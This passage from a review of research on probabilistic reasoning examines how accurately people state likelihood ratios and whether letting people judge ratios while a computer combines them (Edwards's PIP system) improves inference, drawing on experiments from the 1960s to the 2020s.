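Griffin and Buehler came close to testing this idea with the engineer and lawyer sketches, for which nobody knows the true likelihood ratio. According to Barbey and Sloman, people saw the base rates through a counting procedure and predicted how many of 10 descriptions would be of engineers. They used the base rates more than people usually do. But they gave the prior odds a weight of 0.62 and the likelihood ratio only 0.39, although Bayes' theorem weights them equally. The comparison is rough because the likelihood ratio came from people's own ratings of how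 typical each sketch was. Thinking in counts seems to have made people pay more attention to the prior, but nothing in the result suggests that they judged the sketches any better.

People's existing beliefs can also distort their answers when they are given real counts. *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* reports that people reasoned more accurately from data that matched their own experience than from data that matched the average person's. In one of its studies, the further a person's experience was from the correct answer, the larger their error. Imagined counts are even more vulnerable because they come from those same beliefs. Someone who imagines the speech in 10 of the 20 coalition cases instead of 15 will get a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

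## How accurate are likelihood ratios that people state directly?

Imagining counts gets harder when evidence includes a lot of incidental detail. Edwards's team ran into this problem while preparing an experiment on military intelligence set in an imaginary 1975. They had written 777 news and sensor reports, and six of the experimenters tried and failed to judge how probable each one was if a particular war was about to break out, and if peace would continue. One report described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag surrounded by candied flowers. Specifying candied edelweiss would have made the report less probable under every hypothesis, although the kind of flower has nothing to do with the risk of war.

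Such details cancel in a likelihood ratio. Suppose one flowered cake in twenty has edelweiss on it, whether or not a war is coming. Mentioning the edelweiss then divides both probabilities by 20 and leaves their ratio unchanged. The team switched to judging ratios and found that this worked well. But the person judging still has to decide whether the detail is irrelevant. If edelweiss were the badge of a faction planning a coup, it would not cancel.

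The students first decided whether a report was more probable if, say, Russia was about to attack Europe or if peace would continue, and then estimated how many times more probable. The six hypotheses made 15 pairs, but five ratios were enough, one comparing each kind of war with peace, because the others follow by division. The instructors found it hard to teach the students to ignore how likely the wars themselves were, and to treat the two hypotheses being compared as the only possibilities. The students learned both after a fair amount of talk and practice.

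One of the five wars was "some other major conflict", and nobody can judge the ratio for that hypothesis without using prior beliefs. Suppose it covers two conflicts, one with a prior probability of 9% and the other with 1%. A report has a 2% chance of appearing before the first conflict and a 50% chance before the second. Its probability given "some other major conflict" is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%. If the two conflicts were equally likely, it would be 26%. So two people can agree about what each conflict would look like and still correctly state ratios that differ almost fourfold.

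The students were very consistent when they judged the same report again. The experiment used 206 of the reports more than once, and for 27 of the 34 students the ratios for a repeated report typically varied by a factor of less than 1.03. (Some of these students stated ratios, while others gave odds or probabilities, from which the researchers calculated the ratios.) This consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructors had taught the students to expect that most reports would mean almost nothing. About 90% of the stated ratios were within a factor of 1.1 of 1, and it is easy to repeat a judgment that a report has no effect. Nobody could check the ratios for accuracy, because the reports were invented.

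### The letter-pair experiment

Lawrence Phillips's experiment with student newspaper editors, in the same report by Edwards, did have right answers. Phillips approached only men who had written at least 4,000 words of editorials in the autumn term of 1964. A computer counted how often each letter pair began or ended a word in their writing. It counted a two-letter word as both a beginning and an ending, so in "'My hero!' he roared", "he" begins two words and ends one. Dividing an editor's count of beginnings for a pair by his count of endings gave the true likelihood ratio for that pair in his own writing.

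Each editor first stated his ratios for the 30 letter pairs without seeing the counts. He then revised his odds during the 40 sequences of draws described in the first section, and finally judged the same 30 pairs again. Most pairs were weak evidence. On average, only six of the 30 were more than three times as common in one position as in the other. The strongest were "th", which was 12 times as common at the beginnings of words as at the ends, and "he", which was ten times as common at the ends.

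The stated ratios were only moderately accurate. On a logarithmic scale, their average correlation with the true ratios was 0.50 in the first round and 0.60 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match in order and spacing and 0 would be no relationship. The true ratios of any two editors had a correlation between 0.81 and 0.96, so an editor would have done much better by using a colleague's word counts. It isn't certain that the editors improved between the two rounds. In Phillips's Bayesian analysis, the odds in favour of improvement rose from 1.23 to 3.28, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7.

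Phillips also fitted a line to each editor's answers, which amounts to the equation

stated ratio = bias × (true ratio)^slope

The ratios are for beginnings against endings. A perfect judge has a bias of 1 and a slope of 1. The table's last column gives the slope for the implied ratios, which Phillips calculated from the changes in each editor's odds.

| Editor | Slope, first round | Slope, second round | Bias, first round | Bias, second round | Slope of implied ratios |
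|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 3.68 | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 3.04 | 1.72 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Five of the six editors had slopes below 1 in both rounds. With a slope of 0.44, for example, a tenfold difference between the true ratios of two letter pairs becomes a difference of about 2.8 times between the stated ratios. Phillips interpreted this to mean that these editors thought the letter pairs were less informative than they were.

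But someone can have a low slope without being too cautious. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the stated ratios divided by the spread of the true ones, so an editor whose ratios are as widely spread as the true ones but have a correlation of 0.6 with them will have a slope of 0.6. In the second round, editors 1, 2 and 3 all gave ratios more widely spread than the true ones. Editors 1 and 3 had slopes below 1 because they were often wrong about which pairs were strong evidence, not because they avoided large numbers.

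Anyone using a stated ratio needs to estimate the true one. Phillips's figures allow a rough estimate, because squaring the correlation and dividing by the slope gives the slope for predicting true ratios from stated ones. When two of an editor's stated ratios in the second round differed by a factor of 10, the true ratios differed on average by a factor of only about 3 to 7 for five of the editors, and by about 25 for editor 6. So most of the editors spread their ratios too widely for how little they knew. An editor's highest ratios tend to include those he happened to guess too high, so a user should usually move them back towards the middle.

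This complicates the idea that people understate evidence. In the stick experiments, students who knew the two populations gave ratios for single sticks that were too extreme. Most of the editors had slopes below 1, but a colleague who used their ratios without adjusting them would still usually have overreacted to the differences between letter pairs.

### Stated and implied ratios compared

The editors ranked the letter pairs about equally well by either method. The average correlation with the true ratios was about 0.56 for the implied ratios and 0.60 for the stated ratios in the second round. But the slopes of the implied ratios were between 0.01 and 0.31, so when the true ratios of two pairs differed by a factor of 10, the effects on an editor's odds differed by a factor of about 2 at most. Five of the six editors had a lower slope for implied ratios than for stated ones. Editor 4 did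 not, mainly because his stated ratios were already very close together.

While revising their odds, the editors seem to have treated most letter pairs as almost no evidence and waited for a few obvious ones. All of them said they had watched for "th" and "he", the first and last two letters of "the", and three editors' revisions implied higher likelihood ratios for these pairs than for any others. Phillips concluded that the conservatism came partly from misjudging the letter pairs and partly from having to combine them. Judging by the slopes, combining them contributed more to the conservatism for most of the editors.

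The comparison with the true ratios may be a little unfair, as Phillips acknowledged. He calculated the true ratios from one term's editorials, while the editors probably relied on everything they had written, or on their general sense of English. But this difference is unlikely to explain most of the errors. The true ratios hardly varied between editors, so a good general sense of English should have been a reliable guide.

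### How a small bias grows

In the first round, all six editors also gave ratios that favoured the beginnings of words too much, though editor 6's bias was tiny. In the second round, four still did so and the other two had no measurable bias. Perhaps words that start with two given letters are easier to think of than words that end with them.

Editor 1's second-round bias of 1.32 hardly matters for a single letter pair. He would give a pair that was equally common in both positions a ratio of 1.32 instead of 1. But the bias affects every pair, so over ten pairs it multiplies the odds by 1.32¹⁰, or about 16. If he started at even odds, ten pairs that were no evidence would leave him 94% sure that they came from the bag of word beginnings. Editor 3's bias of 1.72 would multiply the odds by more than 200 over ten pairs.

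Random errors do much less harm because they partly cancel. If each of an editor's ratios were equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.32, the typical error after ten pairs would be a factor of 1.32 raised to the square root of 10, or about 2.4.

Because of this bias, when Phillips multiplied the editors' stated ratios together, one set of median odds favoured the wrong bag. He corrected this by dividing out each editor's bias, which he could do because he knew the true ratios. An analyst with ten real reports and no true ratios can't make that correction, and may not know the direction of the bias. Asking several people might not help either, since the editors were biased in the same direction.

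### Are people better at judging impact than probability?

More recent studies have mostly asked people for impact judgments, which are judgments of how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, without requiring a ratio. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of evidential impact on perceptual probabilistic judgments*, explain how these differ from probability judgments. If someone picks a figure at random from 12 white circles, 12 black circles, 20 white triangles and 4 black triangles, and tells you that it is a circle, it is equally likely to be black or white. But before you knew the shape, the chance of black was only a third, so learning that it is a circle supports black. The likelihood ratio is 2, because 75% of the black figures are circles, compared with 37.5% of the white ones.

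Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016, *Judging the probability of hypotheses versus the impact of evidence*) tested whether people judge probabilities or the impact of evidence more accurately. They needed real-life evidence with known probabilities, so they asked 100 male and 100 female students at University College London whether, for example, they could ski, liked cigars or had a driving licence. The answers gave the true probability of each trait for men and for women, and the true impact of learning a student's sex.

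They then combined 28 traits with each sex to make 56 items, such as how probable it is that a male student likes cigars, and how much his being male supports the idea that he does. The items included equal numbers of probable and improbable traits. Within each group, the student's sex supported the trait in a third of the items, counted against it in another third and made no difference in the rest. A new group of students from the same university judged the probability and the impact for every item twice, 7–10 days apart.

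The impact judgments were closer to the true values than the probability judgments, and they changed less between the two sessions. They also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments. Tentori and colleagues conclude that people reason more from the impact of evidence than from the probability of the hypothesis.

One possible reason is that judging impact takes less knowledge than judging probability. Suppose 40 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women had said they liked cigars. To judge the probability that a man likes cigars, you need to know that about 40% of men do. To judge that being male supports liking cigars, you need to know only that men like them more often than women do. The exact likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, since men would make up 67% of those who like cigars and 43% of those who don't. But a person could get the direction right, and some idea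 of the strength, without knowing any of these figures. Edwards's team gave a similar reason for preferring ratios to separate probabilities.

People also seem able to distinguish impact from probability when asked about each. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes an experiment about a person, O., with a degree in violin performance. Most participants said that the degree supported O. giving music lessons more than O. owning an umbrella, but recognised that owning an umbrella was more probable. Yet when they had to choose the most probable description of O., those who made an error mostly chose the detail with more impact. The correct answer was that O. is an expert mountaineer, because adding a detail to that description cannot make it more probable. Of those who chose a longer description, 83% picked the mountaineer who gives music lessons and 17% the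 mountaineer who owns an umbrella.

Mangiarulo and colleagues looked for the same confusion in simpler material. They showed 104 students sets of figures for three or four seconds each, then told them one feature of a figure drawn from the set, such as its colour. The students guessed another feature, such as its shape, and earned €0.15 for each correct answer. When the evidence supported the more probable answer, they were wrong 27% to 33% of the time, depending on the experiment. When it counted against the more probable answer, they were wrong 48% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. But the effect was uneven. In the first experiment, students told the colour chose the shape it supported 70% of the time, while those told the shape chose the colour it supported only 45% of the time.

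### Why an impact rating is not a likelihood ratio

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to ask people about evidence directly, but a good impact rating is not the same as an accurate likelihood ratio. One common formula for impact, which Mangiarulo and colleagues use because it has matched people's intuitive ratings well, subtracts the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false from its probability if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the sum of the two. This turns a likelihood ratio LR into a score between −1 and 1:

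impact = (LR − 1) / (LR + 1)

| Likelihood ratio | Impact score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

Near the top of the scale, very different ratios have almost the same score. Someone who rates a piece of evidence at 0.98 when the correct score is 0.998 has made a tiny error on this scale, but the ratio their rating implies is a tenth of the correct one. So people could give excellent impact ratings and still be poor judges of strong evidence. Errors in the score change the ratio much less at the lower end, where scores of 0.3 and 0.4 correspond to ratios of about 1.9 and 2.3.

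It is also unclear whether people's ratings follow this formula. Rusconi, Marelli and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence Evaluation*, gave students problems about a planet with two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos. The students knew how common each kind was and what share of each had certain features. They rated either how useful a creature's answer was for identifying its kind or how far the answer raised or lowered their belief. Another formula, measure Z, fitted these ratings better than the one above, known as measure L. Earlier studies had disagreed about which fits better.

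The choice matters because Z depends on the prior probability. When evidence supports a hypothesis, Z is the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers. Suppose a creature's answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of Glom. If 25% of creatures are Gloms, the probability rises to 57%, which covers 43% of the distance to certainty. If 75% are Gloms, it rises to 92%, which covers 69% of the distance. A person whose ratings followed Z would therefore rate the same evidence 0.43 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A researcher who mistook these ratings for scores on measure L would convert them into likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 5.5.

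If people's ratings do follow Z, nobody can recover a likelihood ratio from them without also knowing the prior each person had in mind. That would defeat the purpose of sharing assessments of evidence between people with different priors. Ratings may also depend on second-order probability, meaning how uncertain the probabilities themselves are. In *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, Tentori, Crupi and Osherson argue from their experiments that no formula based only on the probabilities of the evidence and the hypothesis can fully describe people's impact judgments.

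### Forgetting the rival hypothesis

Griffin and Tversky suspected that people pay too little attention to how well evidence fits the rival hypothesis. Michael Doherty and colleagues had named this habit *pseudodiagnosticity* in 1979. In their experiment, people had to work out which of two islands an old pot came from and could choose which statistics to see. A feature of the pot was informative only if they knew how common it was on both islands, but many asked mostly about one island. In 1983, Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff found that people often did better at recognizing that they needed both figures, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

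*Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of a deluded patient who sees a police car in a busy street and concludes that the police are chasing her. Suppose she would have a 90% chance of seeing a police car if they were chasing her, and a 60% chance if they were not. Seeing the car then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but if she thinks only about the 90%, she will find the evidence very strong. On a deserted country road, the second figure might be 1%, which would raise the ratio to 90 even though the first figure stayed the same.

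People asked for a likelihood ratio can still think mainly about one hypothesis, although naming both in the question should help. This might explain the editors' shared bias towards word beginnings, if they thought mostly about how readily a pair of letters starts a word and too little about how often it ends one. Phillips did not test this, and he could not have detected it from the ratios alone.

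People may also overlook the evidence that a missing clue provides. D'Addario and Cherubini (2013), in *Integration of base rates and new information in an abstract hypothesis-testing task*, gave people problems about two decks of cards, in which some clues were present and others absent. Their judgments depended on the base rates and the strength of the clues that were present. The combined strength of all the clues, including the absent ones, did not predict their judgments.

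The absence of a clue can be stronger evidence than its presence. Suppose 90% of the cards in one deck have a star, compared with 50% in another. Drawing a card with a star has a likelihood ratio of 90/50, or 1.8, in favour of the first deck. Drawing one without a star has a ratio of 50/10, or 5, in favour of the second. An analyst who states ratios only for the reports that arrive will miss the evidence from those that don't, however well they judge the rest.

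## Does it help to let people judge ratios and a computer combine them?

In 1962 Edwards proposed a system he called probabilistic information processing (PIP), in which people would judge the likelihood ratio of each report and a computer would multiply the ratios together. Once people have supplied the ratios, only arithmetic is left, and Edwards thought that "arithmetic should never be done by men when there is a machine handy". The proposal assumes that misaggregation is the main cause of conservatism.

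His main example was a military command centre watching for an attack. Clerks or machines would discard irrelevant signals and put the rest into a standard form. Experts would judge a likelihood ratio for each report, and the computer would update and display the probability of each hypothesis. An experienced officer would watch the display and could overrule the computer if its results became absurd. Each calculation would use the previous result as its prior, so people would have to supply prior odds only at the start.

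With five hypotheses, the experts would have to judge four ratios for each report, or 400 ratios for 100 reports. But each judgment is a small task, and different experts could handle reports from different sources. People would still have to list the hypotheses, because PIP can only compare the ones it is given.

### A fictional world in 1975

Edwards's main test of PIP was the military simulation from the previous section, with its 777 invented reports. Students played duty officers in the basement of the Pentagon in 1975. They studied a 50-page history in which Russia had lost a border war to China, NATO had collapsed, and Japan was rich but had no armed forces. There were six hypotheses about the next 30 days:

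- Russia and China attack North America
- Russia attacks the European confederation
- Russia attacks the United Arab Republic
- China attacks Japan
- some other major conflict breaks out
- peace continues

The experimenters assembled 18 scenarios of 60 reports each. The reports came from early-warning radar, satellite photographs, spies and diplomats. According to one, Soviet paratroop units had grown by about 20% in eight months. According to another, an unusually large force of submarines had left Vladivostok, probably for exercises. The experimenters deliberately kept the evidence weak because any system should do well with strong evidence.

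Edwards recruited 75 students, taught them about this world for around ten hours, and kept the 36 who did best in a difficult exam. Two dropped out. The remaining 34 worked in four groups, which read the same reports but answered different questions about them. Eight students judged likelihood ratios, which a computer combined. Ten gave odds and revised them after each report. Another ten named a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay 100 if a particular war broke out and nothing if peace continued. Edwards meant this group to represent existing practice, in which a commander looks at the reports and decides what to do. The last six gave probabilities. Every group compared each war with peace and began at odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

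The groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed. The logarithms of their final odds had correlations of 0.85 or more with those from PIP. But PIP's odds were much more extreme:

| Group | Odds on war when PIP gave 99 to 1 | Slope on PIP's log odds | PIP's efficiency compared with this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current odds | 4.0 to 1 | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| Insurance prices | 1.9 to 1 | 0.27 | 3.7 times |
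| Probabilities | 4.6 to 1 | 0.39 | 2.6 times |

A slope of 0.42 means that evidence that moved PIP's log odds by 1 moved the odds group's by 0.42 on average. Edwards called a system more efficient if the same evidence moved it further, so PIP's relative efficiency is 1 divided by the slope. His report inconsistently describes PIP as four times, five times and "close to 400 percent more" efficient than insurance prices. The slope for insurance prices gives 3.7 times, or about 270% more. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), the published version, reports that when PIP gives odds of 99 to 1, the next best system gives 4.5 to 1, close to the figure for the probability group.

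The slopes are a better guide than the odds at any one point, because the ratio group also leaned towards peace. When the odds group finished where it had started, at 5 to 1 for peace, PIP typically gave 12.4 to 1 for peace. The groups leaned by different amounts, so in the table the probability group gave higher odds on war than the odds group despite its lower slope.

Much of PIP's advantage came from a small number of judgments. Each student made 5,400 judgments across the 18 scenarios, five for each report. The average student in the ratio group gave a ratio above 2, in one direction or the other, about 105 times. Students in the other groups changed their odds by that much only 10 to 16 times.

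### More extreme is not more accurate

A slope of 0.42 shows only how the two groups compare. If the ratio group gave the evidence the right weight, the odds group had an evidence weight of 0.42 and was very conservative. If the odds group was right, the ratio group had an evidence weight of about 2.4, and PIP made it badly overconfident. The experimenters had invented the reports, so there was no correct answer to check either group against. Edwards acknowledged that the results couldn't show which groups were biased.

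The experiments with chips make conservatism a reasonable guess, but most of the reports were very weak evidence, which people sometimes overrate. Small errors also compound over 60 reports, as the newspaper editors' bias did over ten letter pairs. If 60 independent reports all point towards war, each with a true ratio of 1.05, together they should multiply the odds by about 19. If a student rounds each ratio down to 1, the odds won't change, but if the student rounds each up to 1.1, the odds will be multiplied by about 300.

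Edwards did not simply compare how much probability each system gave to the truth, because when the evidence is misleading, a better judgment of it can give the truth less probability. Suppose someone draws six chips from a bag that is 70% red, and by bad luck five are blue. One person says there is a 45% chance that the bag is the mostly red one, and another says 5%. The correct answer from the evidence is 3%, so the second person judged the evidence better, although the first gave more probability to the truth.

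He proposed instead that, when several systems eventually reach the same conclusion, the best is the one that needs the least evidence to reach it, provided it reverses its conclusion just as easily when the evidence points the other way. But a system that exaggerates the strength of all evidence would pass this test. It would reach the conclusion early, and because it would also exaggerate contrary evidence, it would have no special difficulty reversing its conclusion. To tell whether PIP is accurate, we need many cases in which the experimenter knows the right answer or can calculate it.

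### Trials with a known answer

Kaplan and Newman (1963), in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, asked 18 students to imagine that an enemy was dropping 40 nuclear bombs on the United States. The enemy was aiming them all at one kind of target (military, industrial or civilian), but its aim was poor. The students saw where each bomb landed. In one condition, they judged directly how probable it was that the enemy was aiming at each kind of target. In the other, they judged how probable the landing point would be if the enemy was aiming at each kind, and a computer applied Bayes' theorem to these judgments.

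PIP gave the true target more probability, and reached its highest level sooner, in eight of the nine versions of the task. However, the task was very easy. In most versions, an exact calculation reached its maximum of 98% after two bombs, because the early likelihood ratios were between 60 and 90. A student could misjudge such evidence badly and still do well with PIP. If all 40 bombs had favoured the true target and a student had given each a ratio of only 1.5, the computer would have multiplied the odds by about 11 million. Kaplan and Newman said that the ratios only had to favour the correct hypothesis. So the trial shows that a computer can accumulate weak judgments, but not that the students' ratios were accurate.

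The comparison was also unfair to direct judgment. The students' three probabilities didn't have to add up to 1, so a program rescaled them afterwards. A student who wrote 0.7 for military targets and 0.3 for each of the other two would have ended up with 0.54 for military targets. Some students remarked that they were "quite sure" and then wrote only 0.6 or 0.7. Later critics at Ohio State University added that the instructions contained too little about building up an opinion from one bomb to the next.

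A second bombing study, by Kaplan, Sarah Lichtenstein and Newman, produced results slightly unfavorable to PIP. Phillips writes in Edwards's report that the experimenters made the bombing so complicated that the students apparently relied on a simpler idea of how it worked. Ratios based on a wrong idea can all err in the same direction, and multiplying them then compounds the error.

The Ohio State critics ran a harder test. Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, had four experienced students watch an imaginary enemy's forces gather near its borders. One of eight plans lay behind each build-up, and the students estimated the probability of each plan. They had information on 25 features, such as the number of air squadrons, and the experimenters had set the true probability of each feature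 under each plan. The students also estimated how probable each possible feature was under each plan, and a computer used these estimates to calculate its own probabilities for the plans.

Over 30 four-hour sessions, the computer's first choice was right in 387 of 716 cases (54%) and the students' own first choice in 339 (47%), a statistically significant difference. Guessing would have been right about 12.5% of the time. The average probability given to the correct plan did not differ significantly between the computer and the students. The computer gave it a higher probability for about the first 15 sessions, and then the students caught up.

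The computer may have chosen better because it used all 25 features. According to a questionnaire, two of the four students were still ignoring at least eight features after the 28th session, while one of the better students used as many as 23. Using all the evidence is a different benefit from correcting overly cautious estimates, because a person who ignores a third of the evidence may choose the wrong hypothesis.

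Schum and colleagues expected PIP's advantage to grow when they made the reconnaissance reports less precise, but their second experiment didn't confirm it. The students' first choice was right in 406 of 720 cases and PIP's in 400. With the poorest reports, PIP was right slightly more often, in 136 cases against the students' 121, but this could easily have been chance. The students also gave the correct plan more probability than PIP did, which the researchers put down to overconfidence. Nobody penalised the students for mistakes, and writing 1.0 beside one plan was less work than dividing the probability among eight.

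These students weren't too cautious, so PIP had no conservatism to correct. They had also practised for many sessions and learned the right answer after each one, so they could keep count of how often each feature went with each plan, which an analyst trying to predict an unprecedented war can't do.

Phillips's letter-pair experiment gave the editors no counts, so it was closer to that situation. By the end of a ten-pair sequence, the odds they stated directly were about a twentieth as extreme as the correct odds for word beginnings, and less than a thousandth as extreme for word endings. After Phillips corrected for the editors' bias, the odds from PIP fell between the correct odds and the editors' own. Edwards's description of PIP as "far superior" in this experiment holds only with that correction.

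Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, consider Gloria Wheeler's 1972 thesis by far the strongest support for PIP. Her task used simpler evidence: people judged which of two normal distributions had produced a set of data. Their own final odds were very conservative, but the odds that PIP calculated from their ratios were nearly correct for both weak and strong evidence. This held for individuals as well as for group averages. The result fits the stick experiments, in which people who knew the two populations did not underrate single items.

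### When reports overlap

PIP needs independent items of evidence, or ratios that already allow for the overlap between them. In the 1975 simulation, the experimenters wrote the reports so that almost any report could follow any other. The students found this unnatural, and their instructors compared it to a news wire, where one story usually has nothing to do with the next. Edwards conceded that this was the least realistic part of the simulation and that it may have suited PIP especially well. He cited work at Ohio State suggesting that PIP would still do best with an unfolding story, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

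Suppose three reports say that troops are moving towards a border, and each has a likelihood ratio of 4. If all three repeat the same informant, their combined ratio is still about 4. A computer that treats them as independent will multiply the ratios to get 64. Starting from odds of 1 to 10, it will put the probability of an attack at 86% when it should be about 29%. A conservative person who reads all three reports may come closer to the right answer by accident.

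In a 1972 experiment by Domas and Peterson, which Fischer and colleagues describe, PIP did better than people's direct judgments when the items were independent, but the direct judgments were closer to the correct answers when the items were redundant.

Overlap doesn't always change which hypothesis is more probable. In another 1972 study, Lichtenstein compared two statistical models that used a personality questionnaire to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. Only one allowed for the overlap between the questionnaire's scales, but both made the same number of correct diagnoses. However, she counted a diagnosis as correct whenever the model gave the right condition a probability above 50%. A model that gave 99% when it should have given 60% would have scored just as well, although the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to act.

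Experts can judge each report in light of earlier ones, as in Edwards's murder case, but then they do some of the combining that was meant for the computer. They must remember which earlier reports are relevant and work out how much of the new one those reports already cover. In a long investigation, that may be most of the difficulty of combining the evidence.

### Why PIP was hard to adopt

PIP never became a routine way of handling military intelligence, probably partly because of its practical demands. The experts had to supply hundreds of ratios, ideally without seeing the computer's current answer, because students who saw it gave less extreme ratios (a later section describes that experiment). Edwards expected that it would be hard to keep the answer from the experts in a real command centre.

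The fixed list of hypotheses was another difficulty. If "some other major conflict" became the most likely explanation, a commander would want to know which conflict. Someone would have to divide that hypothesis into specific conflicts, and the experts would have to judge all the earlier reports again for each one. Edwards left this problem for a later experiment.

PIP's supporters also could not point to better decisions. Fischer and colleagues wrote their review for the US Defense Department's research agency, which was paying for such aids. They reported that field use of decision aids was increasing, but that nobody could say whether the aids had improved real decisions, or by how much. Much of the evidence was anecdotal or came from laboratories.

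The obstacles the reviewers list would apply to almost any system for judging rare events. The most important decisions happen only once, so there is no series of similar cases to score. A good decision can turn out badly, and there is often no objective standard for judging it. A controlled comparison would also require busy officers to work under experimental conditions, and the reviewers thought that insisting on this would soon end the aid's use.

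## Do a person's prior, likelihood ratio and posterior agree?

PIP rests on the assumption that when people's likelihood ratios disagree with their final odds, the ratios are closer to the truth. The disagreement alone can't show this. Suppose someone thinks a hypothesis is 10% likely, sees some evidence, gives it a likelihood ratio of 3 and now thinks the hypothesis is 50% likely. Prior odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 3 give 1 to 3, or 25%. Moving from 10% to 50% would take a ratio of 9.

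Changing any one of the three numbers would make them agree:

| If these are right | The remaining number should be |
|---|---|
| Prior 10%, ratio 3 | Posterior 25% |
| Prior 10%, posterior 50% | Ratio 9 |
| Ratio 3, posterior 50% | Prior 25% |

Because this is a single answer, the numbers fit an evidence weight c of 2 and a prior weight d of 0.5 equally well. The person might also have learned something else in the meantime or misremembered their prior, as the next section discusses.

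In other cases, people's posteriors are more cautious than their likelihood ratios imply. In a 1965 master's thesis on clinical inference, R. J. Schneider found that multiplying nurses' likelihood ratios gave far higher odds than the nurses' own final odds. The newspaper editors' implied ratios were also mostly closer to 1 than their stated ones. As with PIP's more extreme odds, we can tell which number is wrong only if we know the correct answer.

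### Drawing the whole prior

Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, used chips drawn from a bag as evidence, so there was a correct answer for how strong the evidence was. They asked people for complete probability distributions instead of single numbers. Participants saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and adjusted eleven bars to show how probable it was that 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the chips were red. They then saw four red chips and one blue chip, and adjusted the bars again.

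A person's whole prior distribution matters because two people can have the same best guess and still be right to update differently. Suppose both expect a third of the chips to be red. One thinks the bag is probably almost all blue but might be almost all red, while the other expects a mixture with somewhat more blue. After one red chip, the first should expect more than 70% of the chips to be red, and the second only 43%. A researcher who had asked only for their best guesses might wrongly conclude that one of them overreacted.

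The shape of the second drawing also helps separate the two errors. Someone who ignores their prior puts the peak in the wrong place or draws the wrong number of peaks, while someone who underweights the chips draws a peak that is too low. Howe and colleagues fitted two numbers to each drawing, the evidence weight c and a measure of how much of the stated prior the person used. The second number is 0 if the person reasoned as if every proportion had been equally likely and 1 if they used the prior in full. Its scale differs from that of the prior weight d. The first two columns of results describe the average drawing, and the last describes individuals.

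| Source of the prior | Share of prior used | Evidence weight c | People who used less than a tenth of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prior, five chips | 0 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Own prior, as many chips as they liked | 0 | 0.62 | 56% |
| Given a prior with a peak at 80% red | 0.39 | 0.48 | 39% |
| Own prior, five chips (repeat) | 0 | 0.48 | 44% |
| Given a prior like the average person's own | 0.32 | 0.22 | 26% |

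About half the participants drew a prior and then made almost no use of it a minute or so later. Howe and colleagues don't claim to know why. People may have been less sure of their prior than their drawing implied, or they may have found it easier to start afresh. If the drawings overstated their confidence, what looks like base-rate neglect was partly a failure to report the prior accurately.

The evidence weights for the average drawing probably exaggerate conservatism. If people draw sharp peaks in different places, the average of their drawings is flat, which looks conservative. Depending on the condition, 39% to 71% of individuals had a c below 1.

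How much a person used the prior did not predict how much weight they gave the chips, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.18. Howe and colleagues had expected people who relied more on one to rely less on the other, which would also follow from Kopp's idea that the prior and the evidence compete for attention. Comparing conditions gives some sign of such a trade-off, since people who were given a prior in the last experiment used more of it and gave the chips less weight. The experiments can't show whether people's stated likelihood ratios agree with their other numbers, because nobody had to state one.

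### Does coherence signal accuracy?

People whose numbers are coherent, meaning that they agree with one another, might also be more accurate. Early studies by Wright and colleagues found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, object that those studies were too small, and that opposite errors could cancel in the measure of coherence but not in that of accuracy. They also cite evidence that superforecasters, the most accurate 2% in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, are more coherent than other forecasters.

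Their own analysis gives coherent people more weight when averaging a group's answers. In one set of data, 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, such as whether the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, whether it was Buzz Aldrin, and whether it was one or the other. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. If a student answers 70%, 40% and 80%, the nearest coherent answers are 60%, 30% and 90%, and the straight-line distance between the two sets is 0.17. Under one of the formulas that Collins and colleagues tested, at a middle setting, this student would get about 18% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one.

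Weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with a simple average. That figure is the best result from many combinations of formula, setting and group size, and it comes from simulated groups of 100 drawn repeatedly from about 30 students. The benefit was larger when the related statements were far apart than when they came one after another. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give coherent answers even with dozens of other questions in between, while one who is guessing will probably forget the earlier answers and contradict them. When the statements are together, the guesser can make the numbers add up without knowing the answer.

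The same problem would arise with a form that asked for a prior, a likelihood ratio and a posterior on one page. Anyone who knows Bayes' theorem can enter a prior of 10% and a ratio of 3, then calculate a posterior of 25%. The numbers will agree, but a calculated posterior gives no independent check on the other two. The person could also choose a posterior of 50% first, then fill in the ratio of 9 needed to reach it from the same prior. To test whether the person's judgments agree, a researcher would have to ask for the three numbers at different times, among other questions, and preferably without a calculator.

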